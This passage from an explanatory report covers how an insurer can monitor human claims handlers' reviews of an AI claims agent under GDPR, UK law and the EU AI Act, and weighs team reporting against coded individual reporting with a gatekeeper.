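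People also hide things from observers. Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in China where workers had found faster methods but hid them from managers. When Bernstein put curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10% to 15%. This was physical observation of assembly work, so the figure doesn't carry over to insurance. But the same motive could lead handlers to hide an unapproved workflow, including one the insurer ought to approve.

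### Duties under data protection law and the AI Act

A run record with Maria's login is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart. The insurer needs a legal basis for using it, which is usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The insurer must tell handlers what it records and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when it's no longer needed for that purpose. Handlers can ask for a copy of their own data.

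Limits on what the logs can be used for are likely to cause the most trouble on a dashboard. If the insurer tells staff that it logs reviews to test its controls, it can't simply start using the same logs to decide bonuses. Before monitoring employees systematically, an organisation will usually also need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to employees and how to reduce those risks.

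The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects employers to choose the least intrusive method that works. In February 2024 it ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because cards or fobs would have worked. An insurer that wanted to track its handlers' eye movements would struggle to explain why planted tests weren't enough.

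The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects on people, so a flag shouldn't suspend anyone automatically. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these restrictions but kept the right to human intervention. National employment law can add further restrictions. In Germany, for instance, a works council has a say in the introduction of technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance.

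Besides oversight and log-keeping, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The insurer's claims agent may not be high-risk, but an AI tool that evaluates the handlers' performance or behaviour could be, because Annex III covers that use. A plain count of missing reviews probably involves no AI system at all. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system and notify its provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, so triage needs a route for such cases. These duties have been postponed to the same dates as the rest of the high-risk rules.

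### Reporting on teams or on individuals

Airlines mostly deal with honest mistakes, and they learn more about them when pilots have no reason to hide them. Kerviel was lying, and the alerts he triggered became most informative when somebody connected them to one person. An insurer has to expect both honest mistakes and deception, and usually won't know at first which it is facing.

Reporting by team suits the first. It draws attention to workload, training and badly designed rules, and it avoids ranking handlers on a few reviews each. But it can hide a handler who approves everything without reading it, and careful colleagues may resent sharing that person's figures. People in a team of two can also still be identified, so the insurer should combine small teams before showing their results.

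A reasonable compromise is to give each handler a code and have a gatekeeper hold the list that matches codes to names. The gatekeeper should be chosen with the staff and be outside the claims managers' chain of command. The dashboard can then show that one code accounts for nine of the ten missing reviews without naming the handler. Coded data is still personal data, so the privacy duties remain. In a small office, colleagues may also guess whose code it is, and managers should see the codes only when a pattern needs investigating.

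The gatekeeper would start by asking the handler what happened. That conversation should normally stay confidential because warning signs can often have innocent explanations, as the 315 people examined by Société Générale's inspectors show. Giving managers the handler's name is justified if they need it to stop immediate harm, or if there is evidence of a deliberate act, such as approving payments through a second account. It can also be justified if the handler keeps skipping checks after the insurer has supplied the time, training and staff to do them. The handler should see the evidence and have a chance to respond before anyone decides on a penalty, and the insurer should record who asked for the name and why.

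This anonymity should not extend to flag owners. If the head of large claims has left a flag open for 60 days, the dashboard should show their name, because their job gives them the authority to fix the problem.
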